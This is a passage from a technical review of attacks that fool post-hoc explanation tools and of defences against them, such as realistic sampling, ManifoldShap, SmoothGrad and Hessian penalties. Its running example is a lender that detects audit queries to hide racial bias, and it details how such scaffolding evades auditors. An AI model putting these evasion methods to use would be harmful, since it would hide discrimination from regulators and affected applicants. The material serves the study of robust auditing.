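gLIME's improvement on the first two datasets is dramatic. gSHAP did worse than ordinary SHAP on all three, although it did well on COMPAS against an attacker who had prepared only for ordinary SHAP, where it ranked race first in 93% of explanations. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja suspect that the filling-in step is to blame. A generated record may be realistic as a whole, but gSHAP mixes some of its values with the applicant's, and the mixture may not be. An attacker who knows the generator can train the detector on exactly these mixtures.

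The choice of generator mattered as much as the choice of tool. With rbfDataGen, gLIME ranked race first for every COMPAS record when the attacker had prepared for plain LIME, and for none when the attacker had also used rbfDataGen. With MCD-VAE, it ranked race first for 68% and 49% of records, respectively. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja think they chose poor settings for MCD-VAE, and an auditor could make the same mistake.

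IME performed well on COMPAS and German Credit with its original sampling, so realistic sampling could improve it only a little. On Communities and Crime with two decoys, realistic sampling cut IME's detection from 57% to 9%. IME also needs many samples. For a neural network on that dataset it needed an average of 144,183, and each sample compares two outputs of the model. TreeEnsemble reduced the number to 70,020. Across the models and datasets that allowed a comparison, it reduced the number by between 28% and 51%, with a somewhat larger error. Even the reduced number is far above the few thousand queries that LIME usually makes.

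### How much bias the lender has to give up

These detection rates don't measure how often the lender used the biased rule. In another experiment on COMPAS, Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja varied how sure the detector had to be that an input was real before the model applied the biased rule. The auditor used gLIME with TreeEnsemble, and the attacker also trained on TreeEnsemble.

| Required probability that the input is real | Real records that got the biased rule | Explanations that put race first |
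|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 85% | 100% |
| 0.4 | 75% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 75% |
| 0.6 | 28% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 14% | 0% |

The sudden drop between 0.5 and 0.6 is what the two-feature example predicts for a good generator. At 0.5 the detector flagged 46% of the real records, and if it flagged about the same share of the queries, race should still come first. At 0.6 it flagged 72%, and race should disappear. Against plain LIME, an attacker could apply the biased rule to at least 95% of real records at every threshold without race coming first. Against gLIME, the attacker had to give up the biased rule on far more records to hide it, but at 0.6 the lender would still decide 28% of cases by race while every explanation ranked another feature first.

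Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja conclude that detection remains high enough at stricter settings to warn a regulator, especially with gSHAP and gIME. This is hard to accept for gSHAP if the attacker has copied TreeEnsemble, because gSHAP's detection rate then fell from 21% at 0.5 to 4% at 0.7. The rates are also somewhat noisy. With the same settings, gLIME's rate at 0.5 was 75% here but 100% in the earlier table, so a single run doesn't reliably show how often the tool would catch a lender.

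The lender's lost opportunities to use the biased rule also affect how to interpret gSHAP's poor results. At 0.5, the attacker facing ordinary SHAP used the biased rule on 80% of real records, compared with 43% for the attacker facing gSHAP. Among the records that did get the biased rule, ordinary SHAP ranked race first in 25% of explanations and gSHAP in 42%. gSHAP was better by that measure, though it still missed most of these cases.

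A defence can also change the explanations of models that hide no bias. On COMPAS, with four ordinary classifiers, switching to generated queries changed each LIME score by 0.02 to 0.20 on average, depending on the classifier and generator. SHAP scores changed by 0.01 to 0.05 and IME scores by 0.01 to 0.03. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja call the changes to SHAP and IME almost negligible, which seems fair for COMPAS. On a synthetic dataset with eight features, however, gSHAP with MCD-VAE changed each score by up to 0.09 on average. That adds up to about 0.7 over the eight features, which is a lot if the model outputs a probability.

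### Giving nearby records more weight

Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021), in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, did without a generator. Their Neighbourhood SHAP fills in missing features from real reference records, as SHAP does, but it gives more weight to references that resemble the applicant. For a set S of known features,

v(S) = Σ wᵢ f(x_S, rᵢ) / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(−Dᵢ²/σ²)

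x_S stands for the applicant's known features, and rᵢ for the values that reference record i supplies for the remaining features. Dᵢ is the distance between those values and the applicant's own. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. A reference at a distance of 0.5σ gets a weight of 0.78, and one at 2σ gets 0.02. With a very large σ, all the weights are equal and the result is ordinary Kernel SHAP. As σ approaches zero, all the scores also approach zero, because the method compares the applicant only with near-copies.

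If the replacement values are close to the applicant's own, the mixed record lies close to a real one and will usually be realistic too. The method relies on this, and it works less well where data are sparse or the realistic region has gaps. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues also warn that small bandwidths make the scores more variable in such places. One remedy they suggest is to choose σ so that the closest 25% of references carry no more than 75% of the weight.

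Trying several bandwidths requires no extra queries, because σ affects only the weights. A method that draws new records for each neighbourhood has to query the model again for each new bandwidth. With 1,000 feature sets and 100 reference records, for example, that would mean 100,000 more evaluations each time.

The bandwidth affects what the scores mean. When Ghalebikesabi and colleagues explained a model's prediction of bicycle rentals on a very warm day, temperature got a positive score with ordinary SHAP and a negative one with a small bandwidth. The data support both results, since daily rentals generally rise with temperature but, among the hottest days, fall slightly as it gets hotter. An auditor would have to say which comparison fits the question.

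To test the method against attack, they trained two kinds of detector to separate real records from mixed ones. Both did worse as the bandwidth shrank. They then ran the scaffolding attack on COMPAS and explained 10 randomly chosen people with σ = 0.5. The decoy had no effect on the Neighbourhood SHAP scores, and race made up a larger share of the total than with Kernel SHAP. This is encouraging, but ten people are too few to estimate how often the method would fail.

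The result also concerns each feature's share of the total rather than its raw score. If race is coded as 0 or 1, a reference person of a different race gets a weight of at most exp(−1/0.25), or about 0.02, whenever race is one of the replaced features. The raw score for race could therefore be small even for a model that uses only race, and an auditor who set a fixed threshold for a "large" score might miss the bias.

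### Discarding suspicious queries and answers

An auditor can also discard unrealistic queries. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) proposed a way to do this, ManifoldShap, in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*. It makes the usual mixed records, uses a classifier to mark each as realistic or unrealistic, and averages the model's output over only the realistic ones. If four of ten mixed records pass, v(S) is the average of those four outputs. The method needs a trained classifier but no more model evaluations than ordinary SHAP.

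Taufiq and colleagues prove that if two models differ by at most δ everywhere in the region marked as realistic, then v(S) differs by at most δ for every set S. Two models that agree throughout the region therefore get identical scores, so nothing a lender does outside it can affect the explanation. This protection depends on the auditor drawing the region correctly. If the region includes places where the lender's detector already switches to the harmless rule, the guarantee gives no protection there.

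In a synthetic test, the true output depended only on the first of two features, which had a correlation of 0.85. The attacker added five times the second feature to the output, but only outside a region that held 99.9% of the data. Ordinary Shapley values then ranked the second feature higher for more than half of 500 points, while ManifoldShap did so for about 10%. Without the attack, ManifoldShap was somewhat less accurate than ordinary Shapley values, making this mistake for 4% of points compared with none.

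ManifoldShap also did well on COMPAS and on Communities and Crime. Across 500 held-out records from each dataset, it ranked the sensitive feature first in most explanations and never ranked a decoy first. However, the attack and the defence appear to have shared a single classifier. If so, ManifoldShap discarded exactly the queries on which the model hid its bias. A real auditor would have to train a separate classifier and would not know where it disagreed with the lender's.

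The same experiment exposed a weakness in another kind of realistic sampling. Taufiq and colleagues gave the model decoys that were positively correlated with race, then computed Shapley values that fill in the missing features conditionally on the known ones. A decoy ranked first more often than the sensitive feature on both datasets, because any feature that predicts race receives part of race's credit. Whether that is an error depends on what a Shapley value should mean, but it would help the lender hide the model's bias.

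The auditor could also use knockoffs, as Blesch and colleagues do. Swapping any set of features for their knockoffs by definition leaves the joint distribution unchanged, so with exact knockoffs a mixed record would be as realistic as a real one. gSHAP lacked this property. In practice, the auditor has to estimate the knockoffs from data, as with any generator.

Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, looked for suspicious answers instead of suspicious queries. For each query, their method finds the 15 nearest real records and asks whether the model's answer fits the answers it gave to them. The score is

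d_other / (d_same + d_other)

where d_same is the distance to the furthest of these neighbours that got the same answer as the query, and d_other is the distance to the furthest that got a different one. If these distances are 1 and 3, the score is 0.75. If none of the 15 got the same answer, it is zero.

A lender who uses one rule throughout should get broadly similar scores on real records and on queries, while one who switches rules should get many low scores on the queries. Carmichael and Scheirer turn this difference into a single number for the whole model and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. They caught every attack on the three usual datasets without a false alarm, but for LIME the threshold had to lie between 0.11, the highest reading without an attack, and 0.12, the lowest with one. Each of these readings varied by about 0.01 between trials, so nobody could set such a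 threshold in advance for a new dataset. SHAP allowed a much wider range, from 0.00 to 0.12.

They also built a defence that deletes queries with suspicious answers and generates replacements until the explainer has enough. On COMPAS, with LIME and two decoys, the attack reduced their measure of agreement between the explanation and the features the model actually used from 0.31 to 0.10, and the defence restored it to 0.31. The defence was less successful on Communities and Crime with LIME and one decoy, where it raised the sensitive feature only to second place.

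The method's overhead comes mainly from extra queries, since the model must be queried again after each round of deletions. The method needs little data and worked almost as well with 10% of the COMPAS records. However, an attacker could exploit it by choosing a harmless rule that usually agrees with the biased one, perhaps because it uses a close proxy for race. Such a rule would produce few odd answers.

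Carmichael and Scheirer mention a variant of LIME by Shrotri and colleagues that keeps its queries within constraints written by an expert. It mitigates the attack without a trained generator, but the expert has to know what a realistic applicant looks like, and the data have to be discrete.

### Many features, little data and a copied generator

Most of these tools failed on the Communities and Crime dataset. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja point out that many of its 100 features are shares of the same whole. The percentages of different ethnic groups, for instance, should add up to 100. A generator that gets each percentage roughly right can still get the total wrong, and a detector can learn to check the total.

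That can't be the whole explanation, because gLIME with TreeEnsemble failed on this dataset against every attacker. Plain LIME caught one of these attackers, who had trained on MCD-VAE queries, on 99% of records, so the generator turned a correct explanation into a wrong one. This is probably because realistic queries preserve the correlations in the data. LIME's independent noise varies the percentage of white residents separately from the other features, which makes its effect easy to isolate. In realistic records, that percentage changes along with dozens of other features, and a linear fit may rank one of those first. The results of Saito and colleagues fit this reading, since the sensitive feature was usually in the top ten but rarely first.

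Ghalebikesabi and colleagues found that using a small bandwidth in a distance-based method helped less on datasets with more features. They attributed this to the difficulty of measuring meaningful distances in many dimensions.

German Credit has only 1,000 records, and 15 of its 25 features are categorical, so a generator has to learn many rare combinations from very few examples. But the lender's detector also learns from few examples, and the results were correspondingly mixed. With TreeEnsemble, gLIME did well even against an attacker with the same generator, while gSHAP reached only 28% against an attacker who had prepared for ordinary SHAP.

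The lender will usually have more real data than the auditor. In the experiments by Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja, both sides trained on the same records, so the auditor was better placed than it would usually be. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja recommend that the law give inspectors access to the training data of sensitive models. This would help, but a lender who supplies the data can choose what to include.

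An auditor could try to keep the generator secret. On COMPAS, gLIME with TreeEnsemble caught every attacker who had trained on a different generator, so a lender that guesses the wrong generator can be caught. The lender could respond by training one detector on the output of several generators. Neither Saito and colleagues nor Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja tested this attack.

All these attackers also judge each input on its own. Carmichael and Scheirer used 5,000 queries for each LIME explanation. A lender who keeps a log would notice that many similar applications arriving within a minute, however realistic each one looked. Neighbourhood SHAP is particularly easy to detect this way, because it sends the same queries as Kernel SHAP and only afterwards gives the odd ones less weight. Carmichael and Scheirer recommend that auditors limit the rate of their queries to avoid suspicion, but at one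 query every ten seconds, a 5,000-query explanation would take about 14 hours.

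## Can gradient explanations be repaired without retraining the model?

A hospital that has bought a trained image classifier may have its weights but no data, budget or permission to retrain it. The hospital's engineers can still change how they compute explanations from gradients. They can smooth the classifier's function before taking its gradient, average several explanations, or discard the part of the gradient that points away from real data. Smoothing and averaging help mainly against small changes to the input, while discarding part of the gradient defends against an owner who has manipulated the model.

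### Rounding off the kinks

The gradient of max(x₁, x₂) jumps where the two features are equal. Replacing the function's one ReLU with softplus, (1/β) log(1 + exp(βz)), gives

f_β(x₁, x₂) = (1/β) log(exp(βx₁) + exp(βx₂))

The first entry of the smoothed maximum's gradient is 1/(1 + exp(−β(x₁ − x₂))). With β = 10, this is about 0.525 at (1.00, 0.99) and 0.475 at (1.00, 1.01), so a step that used to move all the credit now moves about 5% of it. β = 100 protects much less, because the entry falls from 0.73 to 0.27. With β = 1 the entry hardly changes, but the explanation is less informative. At (1.00, 0.50), it gives the second feature a score of 0.38, even though a small change in that feature has no effect on the exact maximum.

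Dombrowski and colleagues call this repair β-smoothing and apply it only to the copy of the network used for explaining. They prove that if an attacker moves the input along a surface of constant output, the direction of the copy's gradient changes by at most βC times the length of the path, so halving β halves this limit. But C grows with the product of the layers' weights, so the limit may be too loose to be useful for a deep network.

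They first tested β-smoothing on images that an attacker had altered to manipulate the unsmoothed explanation. Lowering β restored the original heat map for every explanation method they considered, and a value of about 1 worked well. They then attacked the smoothed explanations directly, with β = 0.8. These maps matched the attacker's target less closely than before, although the attack changed the images as much or slightly more.

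For five of the six methods, this second attack took smaller steps than the original and fewer of them (at most 500, whereas most of the original attacks took 1,500), so a longer attack might have come closer to the target. But layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which was attacked with the same settings both times, also became harder to manipulate. The defence adds almost no computation, since it needs one forward and one backward pass, like the plain gradient.

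A more basic objection is that the smoothed network isn't the one making the decisions. Rieger and Hansen (2020), in *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations*, argue that using one network to classify and another to explain "defeats the purpose of the explanation". One reply is that the two networks' predictions can be kept close. In the max example, the smoothed output exceeds the true one by at most (log 2)/β, which is 0.07 for β = 10 and 0.69 for β = 1. In a deep network these errors pass from layer to layer, so engineers would have to run both networks on real images to see how often they disagree.

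This reply answers only half of the objection. Two functions can have nearly equal outputs and very different gradients, and β-smoothing works by changing the gradients. If β is high enough for the smoothed copy's heat maps to match the original network's, the copy no longer protects against the attack. Dombrowski and colleagues' attack itself uses such copies, usually raising β from 10 to 100. For DenseNet they had to start at 30, because at lower values the copy's maps did not resemble the original's. A map made with β near 1 is better understood as describing the network's broad behaviour around an image than its exact slope there.

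### Averaging over nearby inputs

SmoothGrad keeps the original network and averages its gradient over N noisy copies of the input:

g(f, x) = (1/N) Σ ∇f(x + εᵢ), where each εᵢ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ

In the max example with σ = 0.1, the first feature's average score goes from about 0.53 to 0.47, much as it does with softplus. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that, for a one-layer ReLU network and a suitable noise distribution, the two methods give exactly the same gradient as the number of copies approaches infinity. With 50 copies, the score would have a standard error of about 0.07, so two runs on the same input could easily differ by more than the attack changes the score.

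Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020) prove in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* that, for any network, SmoothGrad gives the gradient of a different function, the model's output averaged over the noise. The objection to explaining a softplus copy therefore also applies to SmoothGrad, but less strongly, because every output in that average comes from the deployed network.

They also prove that a SmoothGrad map can change by at most 2F/σ² times the distance the input moves, where F is the largest absolute value of the output. If pixel values and the output lie between 0 and 1 and σ = 0.2, the bound is 50 times the distance. Changing each of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour image by 8/255 moves the image by about 12, so the bound allows the map to change by about 600. But under these conditions a SmoothGrad map is never longer than about 4, so two maps can't differ by more than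 about 8. The bound is therefore informative only for much smaller attacks.

The experiments are more useful. Wang and colleagues attacked each explanation method directly for 50 steps, changing each pixel by up to 2, 4, 8 or 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. They also tested Uniform Gradient, a variant of SmoothGrad that draws the noisy copies uniformly from within a radius r of the input. SmoothGrad and Uniform Gradient each used 50 copies per map. The table shows the average cosine distance (lower is better) between the maps before and after the top-k attack, which lowers the scores of the highest-scoring pixels. The averages are the areas under a curve that Wang and colleagues report, divided by the curve's width.

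| Dataset | Plain gradient | Integrated Gradients | SmoothGrad | Uniform Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Flower (photographs of flowers) | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| ImageNet | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

SmoothGrad's averaging roughly halved the damage on ImageNet. It made little difference on CIFAR-10, where the rank correlation between the maps was worse with SmoothGrad (0.56) than with the plain gradient (0.62).

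Wang and colleagues wonder whether the number of pixels explains this pattern, but the noise level differed too. They used twice as much SmoothGrad noise on ImageNet, relative to the range of pixel values, because the maps looked better. The difference was much greater for Uniform Gradient, whose radius was a fifth of the brightness range on ImageNet but only 4 out of 255 on the other two datasets. On CIFAR-10, the strongest attacker could move each pixel four times as far as the averaging reached, so it's not surprising that the averaging gave little protection.

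Averaging also makes the attack require more computation, because each step against a map averaged over 50 copies takes 50 gradients. An attacker might save effort by attacking the plain gradient and hoping that the same image fools the averaged map. When Wang and colleagues tried this on 200 ImageNet images, the attack changed Integrated Gradients considerably more than SmoothGrad or Uniform Gradient.

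Gan, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Is your explanation stable?*, replaced the average with a statistical test on the median. Their method, MeTFA, also explains N noisy copies of the input, and it works with any attribution method. For each feature, it counts how many of the N scores reach a chosen threshold. If the true median were exactly at the threshold, each score would have an even chance of reaching it, and the probability of at least nine out of ten doing so would be about 1%. At the usual 5% level, a feature that reaches the threshold nine times out of ten therefore counts as significantly important, but eight times would not be enough.

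A second version of MeTFA computes a confidence interval for the median and averages only the scores inside it. Suppose nine copies give a pixel a score of 0.2 and one copy gives it 1.0. The ordinary average is 0.28, but this version drops the outlier and returns 0.2. Gan and colleagues report that it helps against both ordinary attacks and attacks designed to counter MeTFA. In one example, it recovered a plausible LRP map for a manipulated picture of an abacus.

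The significance level refers to random noise around the input the explainer receives. If an attacker has altered that input, the noisy copies surround the altered version, and MeTFA may confirm a misleading score with high confidence. Medians can also be less stable than averages. In the max example, each noisy copy gives the first feature a score of 0 or 1, and the share of ones falls from 53% to 47%, so the average hardly changes but the median drops from 1 to 0. With 50 copies, the test would usually find neither feature significant, which seems right for two nearly equal features.

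MeTFA takes N times as much computation as the original explanation. This is manageable for a gradient, but with N = 10, a LIME explanation that uses 2,000 queries would need 20,000.

In their later paper on training more robust networks, Dombrowski and colleagues describe averaging over inputs as more resilient but not completely safe. Reviews still recommend smoothing. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) lists the softplus replacement as a potential defence, and Sarpong and Commey describe stability, which SmoothGrad approximates, as the mathematical fix for these attacks. The experiments above date from 2019 to 2022 and use image classifiers such as VGG-16 and ResNet-50, so it's unclear how well smoothing would work against newer attacks or on much larger models.

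### Averaging over methods

Rieger and Hansen average different explanation methods instead of different inputs. They rescale each heat map so that its scores sum to 1, then take the mean:

g(f, x) = (1/J) Σ gⱼ(f, x)

Rieger and Hansen's average combines three maps: the plain gradient, LRP and Guided Backpropagation, which sets negative values to zero as it passes the gradient back through the network. Each map needs about one backward pass, so the average takes roughly three times as much computation as a plain gradient. They left out Integrated Gradients because it would have taken thirty times as much computation as the others.

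They justify the average with a standard result about squared errors. If a true explanation existed, the squared error of the average map would equal the methods' average squared error minus the spread between the methods. Suppose a pixel's true score is 0.5 and three methods give 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8. Their squared errors average 0.057, while their mean score of 0.6 has a squared error of 0.01. But this result doesn't guarantee protection against an attacker. An attacker who shifts all three maps by the same amount also shifts the average by that amount and leaves the spread unchanged.

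Rieger and Hansen attacked Guided Backpropagation on 100 images and looked at the LRP maps for the same images. The LRP maps moved towards the target much less than the Guided Backpropagation maps did, so an attacker who doesn't know which method the defender uses is at a disadvantage.

They then attacked the average itself, assuming the attacker knew the network, the three methods and how each was weighted. One attack was designed to make the heat map match that of a different image, and another to remove all importance from a central square covering a quarter of the image.

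| Explanation attacked | Rise in correlation with the target map | Rise in overlap of the top 10% of pixels | Mean squared change to the image | Importance left in the central square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.0027 | 6% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.0110 | 2% |
| LRP | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.0047 | 1% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.0102 | 4% |
| Average of the first three | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.0013 | 14% |

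The first three columns of figures concern the target-map attack, and the last concerns the central square.

The average was the hardest to manipulate on every measure, but Rieger and Hansen's claim that it "stays robust" against this attacker is too strong. Correlation still rose by 0.54, a large change, and the second attack removed 86% of the importance from the central square.

The comparison may also overstate the robustness of the average. The attack on it changed the images only about half as much as the attack on the plain gradient did, and far less than the other attacks did. Rieger and Hansen take this as further evidence of robustness, but it could equally mean that the attacker could have changed the images more and got closer to the target. A fairer test would allow every attack to change the images by the same amount.

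Ten people marked the important regions in 90 images, and the average map matched their markings about as well as the best single methods did. Its cosine similarity to the markings was between 0.63 and 0.66 on three networks, compared with 0.45 to 0.47 for the plain gradient. This suggests that averaging doesn't make the maps harder to read, but people's judgements can't show which pixels the network used.

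Rieger and Hansen motivate the defence with the example of a company that wants to hide discriminatory hiring. Such a company could change the network, but their attacker can change only the input. They acknowledge that when an attacker can retrain the network, as in the experiments by Heo and colleagues, the manipulation carries over to all the explanation methods considered. Averaging the manipulated maps would therefore not remove it.

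### Keeping only the directions in which data vary

Smoothing doesn't expose the gender discrimination that the bank hid using its tax column. The bank's score is linear, so its gradient is the same at every input. SmoothGrad therefore returns the manipulated weights, (0.9, 400.1, −1000) for gender, income and taxes, however many noisy copies of the input it uses.

Anders and colleagues project the gradient onto the tangent space, meaning the directions in which real data vary near x:

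g(f, x) = P∇f(x), where P = Σ qᵢqᵢᵀ

The qᵢ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span these directions. In the bank's data, taxes always equal 0.4 times income, so no real applicant differs from another along the direction (0, 0.4, −1). Removing that direction from the manipulated gradient leaves about (0.9, 0.086, 0.034), in which gender again has the largest weight. Projecting the bank's original weights, (0.9, 0.1, 0), gives exactly the same result. Any two models that agree on the whole data manifold have the same slopes along it and therefore the same projected gradient.

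In practice, someone has to estimate P from data. Anders and colleagues used two methods:

1. For simple images, they found the nearest neighbours of x in the training set and fitted a flat surface through them. On FashionMNIST, a dataset of small grey pictures of clothing, they used 200 neighbours and kept 30 directions out of 784.
2. On CIFAR-10, the nearest neighbours of an image were not slight variations of it. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs it, and measured how the reconstruction changed as they varied the code. The directions of greatest change served as the qᵢ.

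The first method adds a search for neighbours and a small fit to each explanation. The second requires training beforehand and the decoder's derivatives for each image. Anders and colleagues report a time of about 48 hours on four GPUs for CIFAR-10, and they describe the task as computationally demanding and challenging for datasets like ImageNet. The method also needs realistic data, which the hospital may not have and which a dishonest bank could select to suit itself.

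They tested the projection on the networks they had trained to produce heat maps shaped like the number 42. The projected maps of the original and manipulated networks looked very similar. They then trained new networks to manipulate the projected maps directly. On FashionMNIST, these maps were considerably harder to manipulate than ordinary ones, even when the attacker more than doubled the weight on the explanation. This adaptive attack is a fairly demanding test, but all of the attacks changed the model rather than the input.

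Projection can sometimes help against input changes. If real data for the max example lie along the line x₁ = x₂, the gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1) both project to (0.5, 0.5), so the projected gradient stays the same when the input crosses the kink. If the data fill the whole plane, projection leaves both gradients unchanged, and the explanation still jumps at the kink.

An owner who chooses the features can exploit the same sharing of credit to hide gender's influence. Suppose the bank drops the tax column and adds nine columns that always equal the applicant's gender. Its weights are 0.9 for gender, 0.1 for income and zero for the new columns, so its decisions stay the same. The projection splits gender's 0.9 equally among the ten identical columns, so each gets 0.09 and income now ranks first with 0.1. An auditor who added up the scores of the matching columns would still find the full 0.9.

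## Does training a smoother model keep its explanations stable?

Smoothing an explanation does not remove the kinks in the deployed network. A developer who still has the training data can instead retrain the network so that its gradient changes direction more slowly, then explain the retrained network directly, without a smoothed copy.

Training a smoother model made gradient explanations more stable in most of the experiments below, sometimes with no loss of accuracy. But most of the experiments use small image datasets, and one large set of them uses random noise instead of an attacker. Attention maps, a common way of explaining transformers, often don't become more stable.

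### How curvature limits the change

Suppose an attacker moves an input from x to x′ in a straight line. Each small step changes the gradient by the Hessian times the step, so the total change is

∇f(x′) − ∇f(x) = ∫₀¹ H(x + t(x′ − x)) (x′ − x) dt

Let ‖H‖ be the square root of the sum of H's squared entries (the Frobenius norm). Multiplying a vector by H cannot lengthen it by more than this factor, which gives the bound

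‖∇f(x′) − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ (largest ‖H‖ along the line) · ‖x′ − x‖

Dombrowski and colleagues derived this result for a path of any shape in their 2020 paper on training. Unlike their 2019 result, it doesn't require the output to stay constant.

The smoothed maximum with β = 10 can come very close to the bound. Its gradient is (p, 1 − p), where p = 1/(1 + exp(−10(x₁ − x₂))), and all four entries of its Hessian have size 10p(1 − p). Since p(1 − p) is never above 0.25, no entry exceeds 2.5, and ‖H‖ is at most 5. The step from (1.00, 0.99) to (1.00, 1.01) has length 0.02, so the gradient can change by at most 0.10. The actual change is about 0.07, because p falls by 0.05 and 1 − p rises by 0.05. If an attacker instead took a step of the same length that raised x₂ and lowered x₁ by equal amounts, the gradient would change by almost exactly 0.10.

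For a ReLU network the bound is infinite, because the gradient jumps at each kink. Dombrowski and colleagues proved a substitute bound for fully connected ReLU networks. If the output stays constant along the path, the squared change in the gradient is at most the number of kinks crossed times the product of the layers' squared weight norms.

### Weight decay, Softplus and a Hessian penalty

The same paper tests three ways of lowering the curvature during training. The first is weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks every weight a little at each training step:

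w ← w − α(∂L₀/∂w + λw)

L₀ is the ordinary training loss, α the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay. The second is to train the network with Softplus in place of ReLU from the start, rather than swapping it in only for the explanation. One inequality covers both. For a fully connected Softplus network with L layers and weight matrices W₁ to W_L,

‖H‖ ≤ (β/4) Σₘ ‖W₁‖² ··· ‖Wₘ‖² · ‖Wₘ₊₁‖ ··· ‖W_L‖

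where m runs from 1 to L. With two layers of norm 2 the limit is 6β, and with two layers of norm 1 it is β/2, so halving the weights lowers it twelvefold. The inequality gives the right direction but says almost nothing about size. In one of the networks they trained, the six layers had an average weight norm of about 11 and the estimated Hessian norm was about 92. For six layers that all had norm 11, the formula would allow more than a trillion.

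The third way is to penalise the Hessian directly, with the loss

L₀ + ζ Σ ‖H(x)‖²

summed over the training inputs. Computing ‖H‖ exactly takes one backward pass per input value, or 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. Dombrowski and colleagues estimate it instead. They draw a random vector v, compute the single number v·∇f, and differentiate that number with respect to the input, which gives Hv after two backward passes. The average of ‖Hv‖² over many random vectors is ‖H‖². For the smoothed maximum at its kink, with random signs for v to keep the arithmetic simple, ‖Hv‖² is 50 when the two signs differ and 0 when they agree. The average is 25, the square of 5. In their networks, one random vector per image already gave the norm to within about 6%.

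They trained well over a hundred versions of one small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. They then added Gaussian noise to all 10,000 test images and correlated the gradient maps from before and after. The table shows a selection of the results at the highest noise level, a standard deviation of 2.5% of the pixel range.

| Weight decay λ | Activation | Hessian penalty ζ | Accuracy | Correlation of maps | Estimated Hessian norm |
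|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ReLU | 0 | 85.8% | 0.32 | – |
| 0.0005 | ReLU | 0 | 88.6% | 0.45 | – |
| 0.005 | ReLU | 0 | 86.1% | 0.62 | – |
| 0.0005 | Softplus, β = 10 | 0 | 88.8% | 0.49 | 92 |
| 0.0005 | Softplus, β = 1 | 0 | 86.8% | 0.63 | 28 |
| 0.0005 | Softplus, β = 10 | 0.000001 | 88.2% | 0.73 | 18 |
| 0.0005 | Softplus, β = 10 | 0.00001 | 87.6% | 0.83 | 7 |
| 0.0005 | Softplus, β = 10 | 0.01 | 82.7% | 0.90 | 0.4 |

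The Hessian penalty produced most of the gain in correlation, raising it from 0.49 to 0.83 while lowering accuracy by about one point. Further gains in correlation came with larger losses of accuracy. The network with a correlation of 0.83 is still more accurate than the plain network in the first row, but that is because weight decay improves accuracy. A developer who already uses weight decay would lose a little accuracy by adding the penalty. Differences of a few tenths of a point are not meaningful here, since the paper lists one network per setting and at least one of them trained badly (64% accuracy, where networks at neighbouring settings reached 80%).

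With ζ = 0.000001 and the same weight decay and Softplus setting, the correlation also rose for other explanation methods, from 0.53 to 0.82 for Integrated Gradients and from 0.91 to 0.98 for layer-wise relevance propagation.

Dombrowski and colleagues call the noisy images adversarially perturbed, but they did not search for a harmful perturbation, and their test favours the penalty. By the reasoning that justifies the estimate, noise with standard deviation σ in each input value changes the gradient by about σ‖H‖ on average, so the experiment measured nearly the same quantity that training had reduced. An attacker who moves the image equally far can move it entirely in the direction of greatest curvature. If all the curvature lay in one direction, this would change the gradient √d times as much as noise does, or about 55 times as much for a CIFAR-10 image.

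### Penalising the direction of greatest curvature

Wang and colleagues targeted this worst case in the same 2020 paper that analysed SmoothGrad. To a first approximation, an input change of length δ can move the gradient by at most δ times the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, ignoring signs. That eigenvalue is the curvature in the most curved direction. Their smooth surface regularisation adds it to the training loss, with a weight that sets the penalty's strength and a factor that keeps the penalty and the original loss on a similar scale.

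They use the Hessian of the training loss rather than of a class score, because a ReLU network's class scores have no second derivative away from the kinks. The loss does, since it passes the scores through a curved function, the softmax, to turn them into probabilities. A formula by Singla and colleagues gives the result without differentiating twice:

H ≈ W (diag(p) − ppᵀ) Wᵀ

W contains the gradients of the class scores, and p contains the predicted probabilities. With two classes, the matrix reduces to p(1 − p)wwᵀ, where p is now the probability of one class and w is the difference between the two gradients. Its largest eigenvalue is p(1 − p)‖w‖².

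The two-class case also shows that the penalty fades on images the network already classifies with confidence. The eigenvalue is 0.25‖w‖² at p = 0.5 but only about 0.01‖w‖² at p = 0.99. The penalty also does not directly account for the kinks, where the gradients of the class scores change, though it can still reduce the jumps there by making all the slopes smaller.

Wang and colleagues report that the penalty consistently made attributions more robust to attacks without significantly reducing accuracy. The penalty also takes less computation than earlier regularisers that had to solve a second-order problem during training. They also found that when the model's surface was smooth, an attack designed for one attribution method was less likely to work on another.

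### Why direction matters more than length

Software usually rescales a gradient map before displaying it, so people see only the relative sizes of the scores. The displayed map stays the same when the gradient changes from (3, 4) to (6, 8), a distance of 5. A change from (3, 4) to (4, 3) is a distance of only 1.4, but it changes which feature ranks first.

A network can reduce a Hessian penalty without making its explanations more stable. Dividing its output by ten divides its gradient and its Hessian by ten, which cuts the penalty a hundredfold but leaves every displayed map as unstable as before. Such scaling also makes the predictions less confident, which the ordinary loss penalises, but something similar seems to happen in the results of Dombrowski and colleagues. A network with β = 10 and strong weight decay (0.005) had a Hessian norm of 9.5 and a map correlation of 0.64. Another,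 with a mild Hessian penalty and no weight decay, had more than twice the Hessian norm, 21.5, but a higher correlation, 0.73. Their accuracies were within half a point. Weight decay probably lowered the first network's curvature partly by shrinking its gradients, which doesn't improve the correlation.

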